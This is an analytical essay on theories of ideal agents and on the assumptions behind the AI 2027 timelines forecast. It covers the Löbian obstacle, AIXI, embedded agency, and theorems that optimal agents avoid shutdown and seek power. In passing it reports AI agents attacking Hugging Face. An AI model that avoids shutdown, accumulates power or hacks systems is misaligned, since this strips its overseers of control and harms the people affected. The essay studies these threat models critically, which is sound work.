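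Yudkowsky's evidence comes from a time when brains did change. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that intelligence wasn't becoming drastically harder to improve, though he calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. Natural selection improved the brains, rather than the brains improving themselves, so this is indirect evidence about how well an intelligent system can improve its own intelligence.

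### Agents that build stronger successors

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to let an agent's capability change within the theory. The announcement of their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A successor may be much more capable than its parent, as long as it pursues the same goals and justifies its actions in the same way.

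A parent agent can't check every decision a smarter successor will make, because if it could work them all out, it would already be as capable as the successor. It needs a general reason to trust the successor instead. In the simplest version of the theory, agents act only on what they can prove, so the parent must prove that whatever its successor concludes will be true, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains.

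Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents a parent agent from proving that a successor with the same axioms, T, is reliable, unless those axioms are inconsistent. To trust the successor in general, the parent has to prove, for every statement P, that if T proves P then P is true. Under the theorem, T can prove this about a statement P only if T can also prove P itself. If T could prove it about every statement, including "1 = 2", T could also prove that 1 equals 2, which would make it inconsistent. The parent could prove the reliability of a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation would then have to be more limited in its reasoning than the last.

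This difficulty is known as the *Löbian obstacle*. One might avoid it by not requiring proof, but small risks add up over many generations. If each generation had a 1% chance of distorting the goals, the chance of at least one distortion in 100 generations would be 63%. With a risk of one in 100,000 per generation, it would be only 0.1%. Proof is attractive because it could keep the risk per generation that low, but companies that use AI to build AI rely on tests and can't prove anything comparable.

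In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) revisit the problem for agents that reason about probabilities. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. Armstrong didn't show that these agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. Their agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations. If these results hold up, the original obstacle came from requiring proof and would be no reason to think that growing capability and stable goals are incompatible.

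### AIXI and the agent outside its world

The best-known theory of an agent with unlimited computing power is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. In outline, AIXI chooses an action in four steps:

1. It considers every world that a computer program could describe.
2. It gives each world an initial weight that halves with every extra bit in the program. A world with a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.
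3. It adjusts the weights to fit what it has observed so far.
4. It works out the consequences of every possible plan in every one of these worlds, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to find out what each will do. AIXI is useful as a precise definition of ideal behaviour. It also holds capability fixed at its maximum. An agent that already makes the best possible use of its observations gains nothing from a faster chip or a better algorithm, so a theory of AIXI can't describe recursive self-improvement.

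In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the term "dualistic" for agents of this kind, which exist outside the world they act on. Their example is Alexei, who plays a video game from his chair. Their contrasting example, Emmy, lives inside her world, as every person and computer does. Each assumption that holds for Alexei but fails for Emmy leads to a separate research problem.

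| What holds for Alexei | What holds for Emmy | Research problem |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations pass through a fixed channel | The world may contain copies of her, so her choice isn't confined to one place | Decision theory |
| He is bigger than the game and can hold a complete model of it | She is smaller than her world and can't | Embedded world-models |
| Nothing in the game changes him | She can alter herself or build a successor | Robust delegation |
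| He doesn't have to reason about his own parts | She consists of parts, which may work towards different goals | Subsystem alignment |

Some of AIXI's limitations follow from its power. Every world AIXI considers must be *lower semicomputable*, which roughly means that a program could approach the right probabilities from below, even if it couldn't compute how close it was. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI itself doesn't meet this condition. If the world contains a second AIXI, the first one doesn't consider the true description of that world. Two ideal agents therefore can't model each other correctly, so AIXI is a poor starting point for modeling a world with several AI systems.

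A natural repair is to let the agent explain its own actions by the same rules as everything else it observes. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies this version, which it calls joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that such a simple change would fail, so hardly anyone had analysed it in detail. The paper reports positive and negative results, some of them surprising.

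### Why an optimal agent keeps its options open

Many arguments for danger from AI rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as power and survival, are useful for almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal agent always chooses the path with the highest total reward, where later rewards may count for less.

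In a made-up example, an agent can end up either shut down or in one of three states behind a door. If we know nothing about the rewards, each of the four states is equally likely to be the best. An optimal agent goes through the door whenever the best state is behind it, which happens in 75% of cases. It doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid shutdown this often, because three of the four states are behind the door.

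Turner and colleagues take any reward function and list every version of it that can be made by swapping rewards between states. Under their general theorem, if the options behind one choice include a copy of those behind another, at least as many versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The theorem doesn't give a figure of 75%. They define a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and future rewards count almost as much as present ones, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the higher of two such numbers.

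These results cover only optimal agents in finite worlds. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions. If designers made shutdown the best outcome in 90% of cases, only 10% of the optimal agents in the example would go through the door.

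*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. The agent need only be *retargetable*, meaning that whenever it chooses from the smaller set of outcomes, swapping some rewards would make it choose from the larger set instead. Perfect maximizers have this property in the example, and so do many agents that learn by trial and error. An agent that makes the same choice regardless of rewards doesn't. Turner and Tadepalli also prove the proportional result that the earlier theorem lacked. If the larger set offers three ways of redirecting the agent for every case in which it would choose shutdown, the agent goes through the door under at least three times as many versions of the rewards, which gives the 75%.

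Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which players explore a temple. An early deep-learning algorithm called DQN was too poor at exploring to leave the first room, so no reward for items elsewhere could make it leave. A better explorer can find those items, and changing the rewards can then make it pursue them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. If they are right, a tendency to seek power might be absent in a weak agent and appear as it improves, in which case a reassuring test of the weak agent would be misleading. This argument no longer holds capability fixed, but the link it draws between capability and retargetability is still informal.

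### From reward functions to trained systems

Both theorems count reward functions, but as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge, the reward that developers use in training may differ from the goal that a system ends up with. Reward changes the network during training, and the finished system needn't pursue reward in unfamiliar situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly address this by considering all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals, and prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid doing so. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions about which goal the agent learns, so the result still depends on how training selects among goals.

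Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that counting can predict behaviour at all. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does something like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states in the four-outcome example, it contains nine of the twelve possible best outcomes, so by the same reasoning 75% of optimal agents would choose to count sheep for ever.

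Defenders of the theorem can accept this, but then designers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all nine states as much the same. Thorstad finds this reply reasonable, but it gives up the idea that the number of states matters, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. A defender could still count only outcomes that differ in some important way, but would then need evidence about which differences matter to trained systems and how often training makes each outcome the best one. The theorems don't supply that evidence.

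Thorstad also questions what follows if agents do seek power in Turner's sense, where power is the ability to achieve one's goals. An agent could seek such power to save the whales. To conclude that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe, one has to show that agents would want so much power that people would permanently lose theirs. Thorstad compares this with his own attitude to money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

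*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but argues that the idea is more likely to predict behaviour if agents get the chance to acquire absolute or nearly absolute power. Whether they get that chance depends on how capable they become compared with everyone else, and a theory that holds capability fixed has to take that as given.

Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o, as evidence about real systems, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about what a system will do when it acts rather than just answers questions. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. Their attack doesn't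 confirm the theorems either, since nobody derived it from a count of reward functions.

### Whether an ideal agent is a good first step

Researchers who study ideal agents know that real ones have limits. Some defend the ideal as an early step, because if we can't say what an agent should do with unlimited computing power, we are unlikely to understand what it should do with less. Computer chess is a favourable example. In principle, a program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, but this would take far too long on any real computer. Practical programs use a recognizable version of this procedure, searching only part of the way and then estimating who is winning. Demski and Garrabrant hope for something similar from AIXI. They use it partly as a contrast to embedded agents, but also as an example of how clearly they would like to understand embedded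 agents.

In *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate*, John Wentworth offers another defence, arguing that many of a theorem's conditions serve only to keep the mathematics simple, and that the central idea survives in a weaker form without them. His example concerns functions such as multiplication, whose result doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. If such a function is continuous and always increases with its inputs, it can be rewritten as addition, as logarithms do for multiplication. Even without the requirement that it always increases, it can still be written as the addition of vectors.

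Wentworth applies this to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which underlies much of the theory of rational agents. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One axiom, completeness, requires that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Critics call this unrealistic. Wentworth replies that an agent without a utility function over some range of outcomes can lose resources within that range, so the core of the theorem still applies there.

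A reader objected that informed critics know about the weaker version and don't believe it. The original theorem has a proof, but its defenders often support the weaker version with little more than assertion. The reader also cited a 1962 paper in which the economist Robert Aumann dropped the completeness axiom and proved that an agent satisfying the other axioms still has a utility function, though not a unique one. Another commenter considered this a minor loss and took the result as support for Wentworth. Aumann's proof shows that relaxing the ideal preserved most of the theory in this case. Wentworth's general claim is a good reason to try the same with other theorems, but their weaker versions would still need to be proved.

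Relaxing the assumption that an agent is optimal sometimes produces a different theory. For example, a perfect chess player could search every line of play to the end, or it could look up the best move in a giant table of every position. If most of the table's entries were missing, the player would have no move in most positions, rather than making bad moves as a beginner does. How a less than optimal player falls short therefore depends on how it finds its moves. A theorem about optimal agents doesn't specify how they find their best actions, so it may be a poor guide to agents that are even slightly less than optimal.

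Models of human reasoning show how limited computation can remove the consistency that defines an ideal reasoner. Ideal Bayesian reasoners take all their evidence into account and never contradict themselves. Thorstad's *Idealization in epistemology*, a review of Daniel Greco's 2023 book of the same name, notes that many cognitive scientists now keep the Bayesian framework but assume that people consult only a random sample of what they remember. Such a reasoner might sample some memories and put the chance of rain at 60%, then sample others and put the chance of a dry day at 50%, for a total of 110%.

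Greco's examples show that a more realistic assumption can fail to solve the problem it was meant to solve. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This sounds far too demanding for real people, so some theorists assume that the chain stops after a few levels. But Greco points out that, on at least one standard measure of complexity, the shorter chain makes a person's state of mind more complex, much as "stop after the fourth repetition" is a longer instruction than "repeat".

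His other example concerns learning. In the standard Bayesian model, people become completely certain of what they learn. A method called Jeffrey conditionalization removes this assumption. For example, if you see a cloth in poor light, you might become only 80% sure that it is red. But the method still takes for granted that your reason for the 80% was a good one, so you can't later discover that it was bad. Suppose that before looking, you thought the colour of the lamp had nothing to do with the colour of the cloth. If you then discover that the lamp is red, you should become less sure about the cloth, yet the method leaves you at 80%.

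Like Friedman, Greco demands that critics of an idealized model offer a better one. Thorstad mostly agrees, but adds that psychologists and behavioural economists have often met this demand with models that describe real people more accurately.

Critics of the power-seeking theorems could train agents of increasing ability in a game with three outcomes behind a door and one outside it, repeat this with many randomly chosen rewards, and test the agents in unfamiliar rooms. If the share that goes through the door approached the optimal agent's 75% as the agents improved, the optimal agent would be a useful limit for systems of that kind. If the share settled at another figure, or varied with the training method, a model of how training shapes an agent's goals would predict more than a theorem about optimal choice.

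## Checking the assumptions of a published forecast

In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over the coding at a leading company in March 2027 and later becomes superintelligent. The group also released the models behind its dates, along with their code, and offered to pay people who found mistakes. A critic soon challenged one of the models in detail, the forecasters replied at length, and they have since built a successor model. Few forecasts in this field have such a full public record, which makes this one a good case for checking what each assumption means and whether the conclusions hold without it.

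### What the forecast concludes

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading company will have a *superhuman coder*. The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these AI coders as it has human research engineers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend, using the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time instead of 50%. In March 2025 this horizon was 15 minutes. The forecasters estimated how long the horizon would have to be for a superhuman coder (Eli Lifland's median was ten years of working time, Nikola Jurkovic's six weeks) and how quickly it would double. They then added time for making such a system cheap and fast, and shortened the result to allow for AI's growing help with research. The second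 method starts from the date when AI is expected to master a set of research-engineering tasks and adds the months needed to close each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases.

With Lifland's estimates, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second gave December 2028. His overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside the models, was 2030. *Comments on AI 2027* records that the title *AI 2027* refers to roughly the most likely single year. The forecasters' medians were later, so the conclusion to check is that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility.

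### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to time horizons growing faster than exponentially even without AI's help with research. In that case, each doubling in the model takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6, so the total for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

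If the curve starts in March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The starting horizon doesn't affect this date because it doesn't appear in the formula. The table shows how many months the curve takes to reach various horizons without the help from AI that the full simulation adds.

| Horizon, in working time | Shrinking doublings, from 15 minutes | Shrinking doublings, from 15 nanoseconds | Constant doublings, from 15 minutes |
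|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 28 | 44.6 | 42 |
| One year | 33 | 44.7 | 58 |
| Ten years | 37 | 44.8 | 73 |
| 1,000 years | 41 | 44.9 | 103 |
| Infinite | 45 | 45 | never |

A starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the ten-year horizon by only eight months. A physicist who blogs as titotal pointed this out in June 2025, in a critique of the model. The forecasters replied in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. If we extend their curve backwards on this principle, a doubling at 15 nanoseconds takes about 16 years, so the delay is no longer absurdly small.

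The reply is sound, and a forecast doesn't need to start from 15 nanoseconds. But the date at which the forecast reaches infinity still depends on only two numbers, the length of the first doubling and the rate at which doublings shrink. The forecasters' 80% interval for the first doubling runs from 2.5 to 9 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, that puts infinity anywhere from 25 to 90 months away. The original model gave no range for the shrinkage rate, but if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, lowering that rate from 10% to 5% moves infinity from 45 months away to 90.

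### What kind of claim the 10% makes

As a negligibility assumption, this would mean that the difference between this curve and the true one doesn't change the date of a superhuman coder by much. The table contradicts this. With Lifland's ten-year requirement, the date is 37 months away if doublings shrink and 73 months away if they don't. AI's help with research narrows the difference in the full simulation, but the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which compares the old model with its successor, reports that the choice of curve still moved the date from January 2027 to September 2028 with every other input at its median.

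The claim is more defensible as a domain assumption, namely that each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last between a horizon of 15 minutes and the horizon of a superhuman coder. The infinity then lies outside the model's range, so it doesn't matter. Near the top of this range, however, a doubling takes only about 25 days, which may be less than the time it takes to produce a new AI system. Lifland also doubts the assumption at the bottom of the range. His coding experience suggests that doublings become substantially easier only at horizons of weeks to months, and when he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at the implications for the model, he found the curve too aggressive at short horizons. If doublings start to shrink only once the horizon reaches a month of working time, the ten-year horizon arrives after 65 months, compared with 37 under the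 original assumption and 73 if doubling time stays constant.

Some evidence also supports reading the choice of curve as an early step. The forecasters say they spent little time comparing curves before publication and chose a simple one. They later tried others but found none that was comparably simple and fitted Lifland's intuitions better. The successor therefore uses the same curve and changes only its median shrinkage, which is now 8%. This would move the point where the curve reaches infinity from 45 to 56 months if the first doubling still took 4.5 months. The forecasters remain open to replacing the curve.

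Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's measurements, and both fit about equally well. The time horizon becomes infinite by 2030 on one curve and reaches a few months on the other. The forecasters agree that many different curves fit the data, so the choice between them depends on theoretical arguments.

### Whether a time horizon can be infinite

Lifland and Jurkovic expressed doubt about infinite horizons in their original paper. They pointed out in a footnote that AI's success rate may keep falling as tasks get longer, as people's does, in which case the horizon would stay finite however good the AI was.

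By December 2025, Lifland had come to think infinite time horizons were likely. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, so an AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length, and succeeds often enough, has an infinite horizon. To show that it would succeed often enough, Lifland imagines human coders working at 100 times normal speed, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, above the 80% that the horizon requires.

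This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the coders can recognize a success. On a task that takes years, all 100 attempts may fail for lack of the same idea. Lifland accepts that a finite horizon is a real possibility, but points out that a superintelligent system would have far more than a hundredfold advantage.

Another of his arguments applies to long but finite horizons. Short tasks depend mainly on specialized knowledge, which differs from task to task, while long tasks depend more on planning, dividing up work and correcting errors, skills that carry over from one long task to the next. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should therefore require less progress than doubling it from one minute to two.

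Both arguments make some eventual acceleration more plausible, but neither supports a particular figure, and 10% from the first doubling onwards is still a guess. Lifland acknowledges that a horizon could double at a constant rate for years and accelerate towards infinity only near the end, though he thinks such an abrupt change unlikely.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues more narrowly that doublings are already getting easier for software tasks whose results are easy to check, because a system that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can keep working for as long as the task lasts. On many other tasks, AI systems have poor judgement and often fail to recognize their mistakes. The trend for checkable tasks could therefore become very steep while a company's less well-defined work remained hard to automate. Lifland's median estimate of the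 time needed to learn to work without outside feedback was six months, with an 80% interval from under one month to nearly four years.

### Assumptions nobody had stated

The largest corrections came from assumptions that the original paper didn't mention. In the first version, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software improved twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. This left out that ideas get harder to find, which is central to Jones's research equation. The forecasters later wrote that they hadn't realized they were making this assumption.

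The full assumption is that diminishing returns to software research change the date of a superhuman coder too little to matter. Lifland tested this in May 2025 by rebuilding the research part of the model so that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. This moved the first method's median 13 months later, the largest effect of any change he made that month. The new version also changed how labour and compute combine, so the 13 months don't measure diminishing returns alone.

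Titotal found another fault by running the model backwards from 2025. The results implied that research in earlier years had been slower with AI than without it. The cause was a programming error in the formula for how AI's help grows. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program multiplied the speed of research by 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Correcting this added nine months to the median. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. A model based on few, noisy measurements can be useful without matching them all, but running this one backwards exposed a mistake that nobody had noticed in its forecasts.

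Fixing all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few found by the forecasters themselves, moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters see such revisions as normal for a young field and maintain that 30% justifies preparing for early arrival. They are right that a 30% chance of such a large change is still a serious possibility, but a reader who had relied on the original median would have been misled by more than two years.

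The successor, released in December 2025, moved the date again. With median inputs it puts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the first method's curve with shrinking doublings. The AI Futures Project divides the difference roughly as follows:

- Two years come from a smaller effect of AI's help with research before the superhuman coder arrives, including diminishing returns and the programming error.
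- One year comes from including experimental compute, which the old model had left out.
- One year comes from slower expected growth in the leading project's compute and staff.
- One year comes from updated estimates of other inputs, mostly for time horizons.

Only the last item includes a comparison with what actually happened. The 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the old model's median inputs implied, which accounts for 0.6 of the five years. The forecasters say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. They made another correction in January 2026, which moved the forecast date for the superhuman coder slightly later still.

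### From coders to superintelligence

*AI 2027* used a separate model for the takeoff. For each step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then divided this time by how much AI would speed up the work. The model held compute fixed. With median inputs, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one.

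The successor emphasizes *research taste* more, meaning the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. To estimate how quickly taste would improve, the forecasters used how fast AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures. With improvements in taste alone, each doubling in the median case takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, so the feedback loop fades. Doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the old model's median case.

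The successor also lets compute grow, so takeoff can continue even where better taste isn't enough to sustain it. As a result, very slow takeoffs are less likely than in the old model, although the median takeoff is slower. The early-step claim that a later version would vary compute was correct. The median case no longer accelerates as it did in the old model, but an explosion of that kind is still within the new model's range of outcomes.

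The successor still assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and it leaves out AI's contribution to designing chips, building factories and expanding the economy. Lifland corrects for such omissions by judgement. He moves his median for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data shortages and unknown mistakes. He also raises the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of fully automated coding from 43% to 60%, largely because three years is long enough for AI to speed up chip production.

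The table sets out the main assumptions as full claims.

| Full claim | Kind | Conclusion that depends on it | Result of testing | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time, from 15 minutes to the horizon of a superhuman coder | Domain, stated | Date of the superhuman coder | Constant doublings move the date from January 2027 to September 2028 | Early arrival as one possibility |
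| Diminishing returns to research are negligible | Negligibility, unstated | How far AI's help brings the date forward | Including them, with related changes, adds 13 months | Nothing, and the successor drops the claim |
| Scarce experimental compute is negligible | Negligibility, unstated | The same | Including it adds about a year | Nothing, and the successor drops the claim |
| Requiring a ten-year horizon makes up for the differences between METR's tasks and real coding | Negligibility, stated | Date of the superhuman coder | No direct test until AI is much closer to that level | Undecided |
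| No disaster, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption occurs | Domain, stated | Every date from the models | Depends on events | A conditional forecast |
| Compute is fixed during takeoff and will vary in a later version | Early-step | Speed of takeoff | The later version has a slower median and fewer very slow takeoffs | The promise, but not the original speed |
| Data improves in step with algorithms (successor) | Negligibility, implicit | Date of automated coding | Lifland expects a slightly later date, but nobody has modeled it | Undecided |
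| AI's effect on chip production and the economy is negligible during takeoff (successor) | Negligibility | Length of takeoff | Lifland adjusts for it by judgement | At most, forecasts of takeoffs well under a year |

The forecasters stated neither of the two assumptions that fail outright. A reader who checked only their list of exclusions, such as wars and government slowdowns, would have missed both.

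### Why a correct date would prove little

Suppose that a superhuman coder had a horizon of 250 hours, close to Jurkovic's estimate, and arrived in August 2027. This would match the original curve, which reaches 250 hours after 29 months. But a curve that doubles every three months reaches 250 hours after 30 months. The arrival date would therefore support both models equally, even though by December 2028 the original curve gives an infinite horizon and the other gives one of about four working years.

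The successor gives a similar result. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, found that his settings put fully automated coding in about 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon is faster than the last, and in 2034 if the doubling time stays constant. But METR's trend has been faster since 2024, and a constant doubling time of about four months moves the 2034 date to 2030. Since both assumptions then give nearly the same date, the arrival of automated coding around 2030 would not be evidence that horizons are growing toward infinity.

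A forecast's date can also be correct because its errors cancel. The original model left out diminishing returns and experimental compute, which made its date too early. A breakthrough that the model also left out could bring the real date forward by the same amount. The next forecast from that model would be wrong unless another breakthrough offset the same omissions.

A poor forecasting method can still produce a plausible date. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted human-level AI from estimates of when computers would match the brain's processing power, and the AI Futures Project thinks their record has been surprisingly good. But in most simulations of the project's own model, software contributes more to progress than training compute does. If that is right, the earlier forecasters reached reasonable dates while leaving out the main cause of progress.

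Testing assumptions separately is more informative. Kokotajlo notes that progress on other benchmarks also sped up in 2024, although nobody expects their scores to go to infinity. He thinks the speedup more likely came from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which they can't keep doing at the same pace. If so, growth should slow down again, whereas the theory that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last predicts that growth will keep speeding up. But he fears that METR will soon be unable to measure horizons long enough to tell, because long tasks are expensive to build and to time people on. AXRP's *50* (2026), an August podcast interview with Lifland, still lists the date when horizons become infinite among its topics.

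The forecasters made a smaller mistake of this kind with a graph they published alongside the scenario. When the results of new AI systems fell close to the graph's curve, Kokotajlo and the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander presented this as early support for *AI 2027*, though Kokotajlo stressed that it was too soon to be sure. The curve hadn't come from the forecasting model, and the code used to draw it contained an error. The forecasters replied that the model's own central curve was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked even better against it. That is a fair answer about the speed of progress, but they conceded that the results said little about whether doubling times shrink.

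### A model of four lines

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) examines how far AI could improve on a fixed stock of chips once it fully automates AI research. The model is only four lines of code and has three main inputs: the initial speed-up from automation, the return to research, and the distance between the first AI systems that fully automate research and the limits of software. It measures progress by how many more AI workers could run in parallel. The AI Futures Project considers this a less natural measure than research taste, and says its own model has the advantage of being able to include growing compute.

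A reader objected that the paper's 40 pages of equations, estimates and simulations suggest much more evidence than exists. The reader's main example was the room for improvement in the brain's learning algorithm, which the paper put at 3- to 30-fold. That range came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess, and known physical limits do little to rule out a factor of 300 or even three million.

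The forecast size of the explosion depends heavily on guesses about how much software efficiency can improve. The paper treats each factor of ten in efficiency as roughly a year of progress at the recent rate. If the room for improvement were 3-million-fold instead of 30-fold, the ceiling would rise by about five years of progress.

Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely. But he denied that this was a flaw in the model. If nobody knows how far software is from its limits, a good model should give a very uncertain answer. The equations make the reasoning transparent, and critics can put in their own numbers. He also argued that the paper contains evidence about how large an explosion would be. For instance, the return to research may already be below 1, in which case progress would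 slow long before it reached any limit.

Both sides have a point. The code helps Davidson and Houlden work out what their guesses imply, and dropping it would make the paper worse. But the code can't make the guesses more reliable, and a reader who sees only a probability distribution can't tell which parts of it come from data. Davidson responded by adding warnings at the top of the paper and beside the estimate of the limits, and removing the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecasts.

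### Signs of trouble in a forecast

The economist Paul Pfleiderer calls a model a *chameleon* when people apply it to the real world until someone questions its assumptions, and then defend it as a mere theoretical exercise. This is close to the retreat that Musgrave described, except that people go back to quoting the conclusion without qualification once the criticism stops.

One passage in the forecasters' reply could serve this purpose. They write that they never asked people to trust the model completely, and they compare *AI 2027* to the wargames armies run to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. A wargame can be useful without giving any probability of war, so the comparison doesn't defend a median date. The reply isn't a chameleon, though, because the forecasters revised their probabilities rather than withdrawing them, published the size of each change, and continued to argue that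 people should use such numbers in decisions like whether to go to law school. Readers can check other models the same way, by asking whether an author who falls back on a weaker reading also gives up the conclusion that depends on the stronger one.

A wide range for one input can add little uncertainty to a forecast date if the model assumes that growth accelerates. Lifland's 80% interval for the horizon that a superhuman coder needs runs from one month to 1,200 years. If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, moving from one end of that interval to the other changes the date by only 13 months, compared with more than five years if every doubling takes the same time.

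The May 2025 revisions show the same thing. Giving the shrinkage rate a range moved the median by one month, while rebuilding the research equation moved it by 13 months. Thousands of simulations with different inputs use the same equations, so, as with robustness analysis, their agreement is no evidence for the equations. A forecaster who doubts a model's structure needs to run a different structure and report both results. The forecasters did this in part by assigning probabilities to exponential and slower growth. The exponential case was mislabelled, because AI's help with research made it grow faster than exponentially in calendar time, and the forecasters have since clarified this.

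A decisive assumption may also be hard to find. In Lifland and Jurkovic's paper, the 10% figure is at the end of a long table entry, and the doubts about infinite horizons are in a footnote. An analysis of how much faster-than-exponential growth matters appeared only in an appendix that Lifland added after publication. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, describes setting the probability of such growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, which required going into the simulation code.

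One reader made a similar complaint about the takeoff model, arguing that assumptions that largely determine the result belong at the front of a paper. Lifland replied that the model doesn't assume a software explosion, since many of its simulations contain none. That answers the objection that the model assumes its conclusion, but not the complaint about where the assumptions are presented. The summary could have given the median with and without shrinking doublings, just as it gave separate results for each forecaster. The successor's interactive website partly addresses this, because visitors can switch to exponential growth and see how far the date moves.
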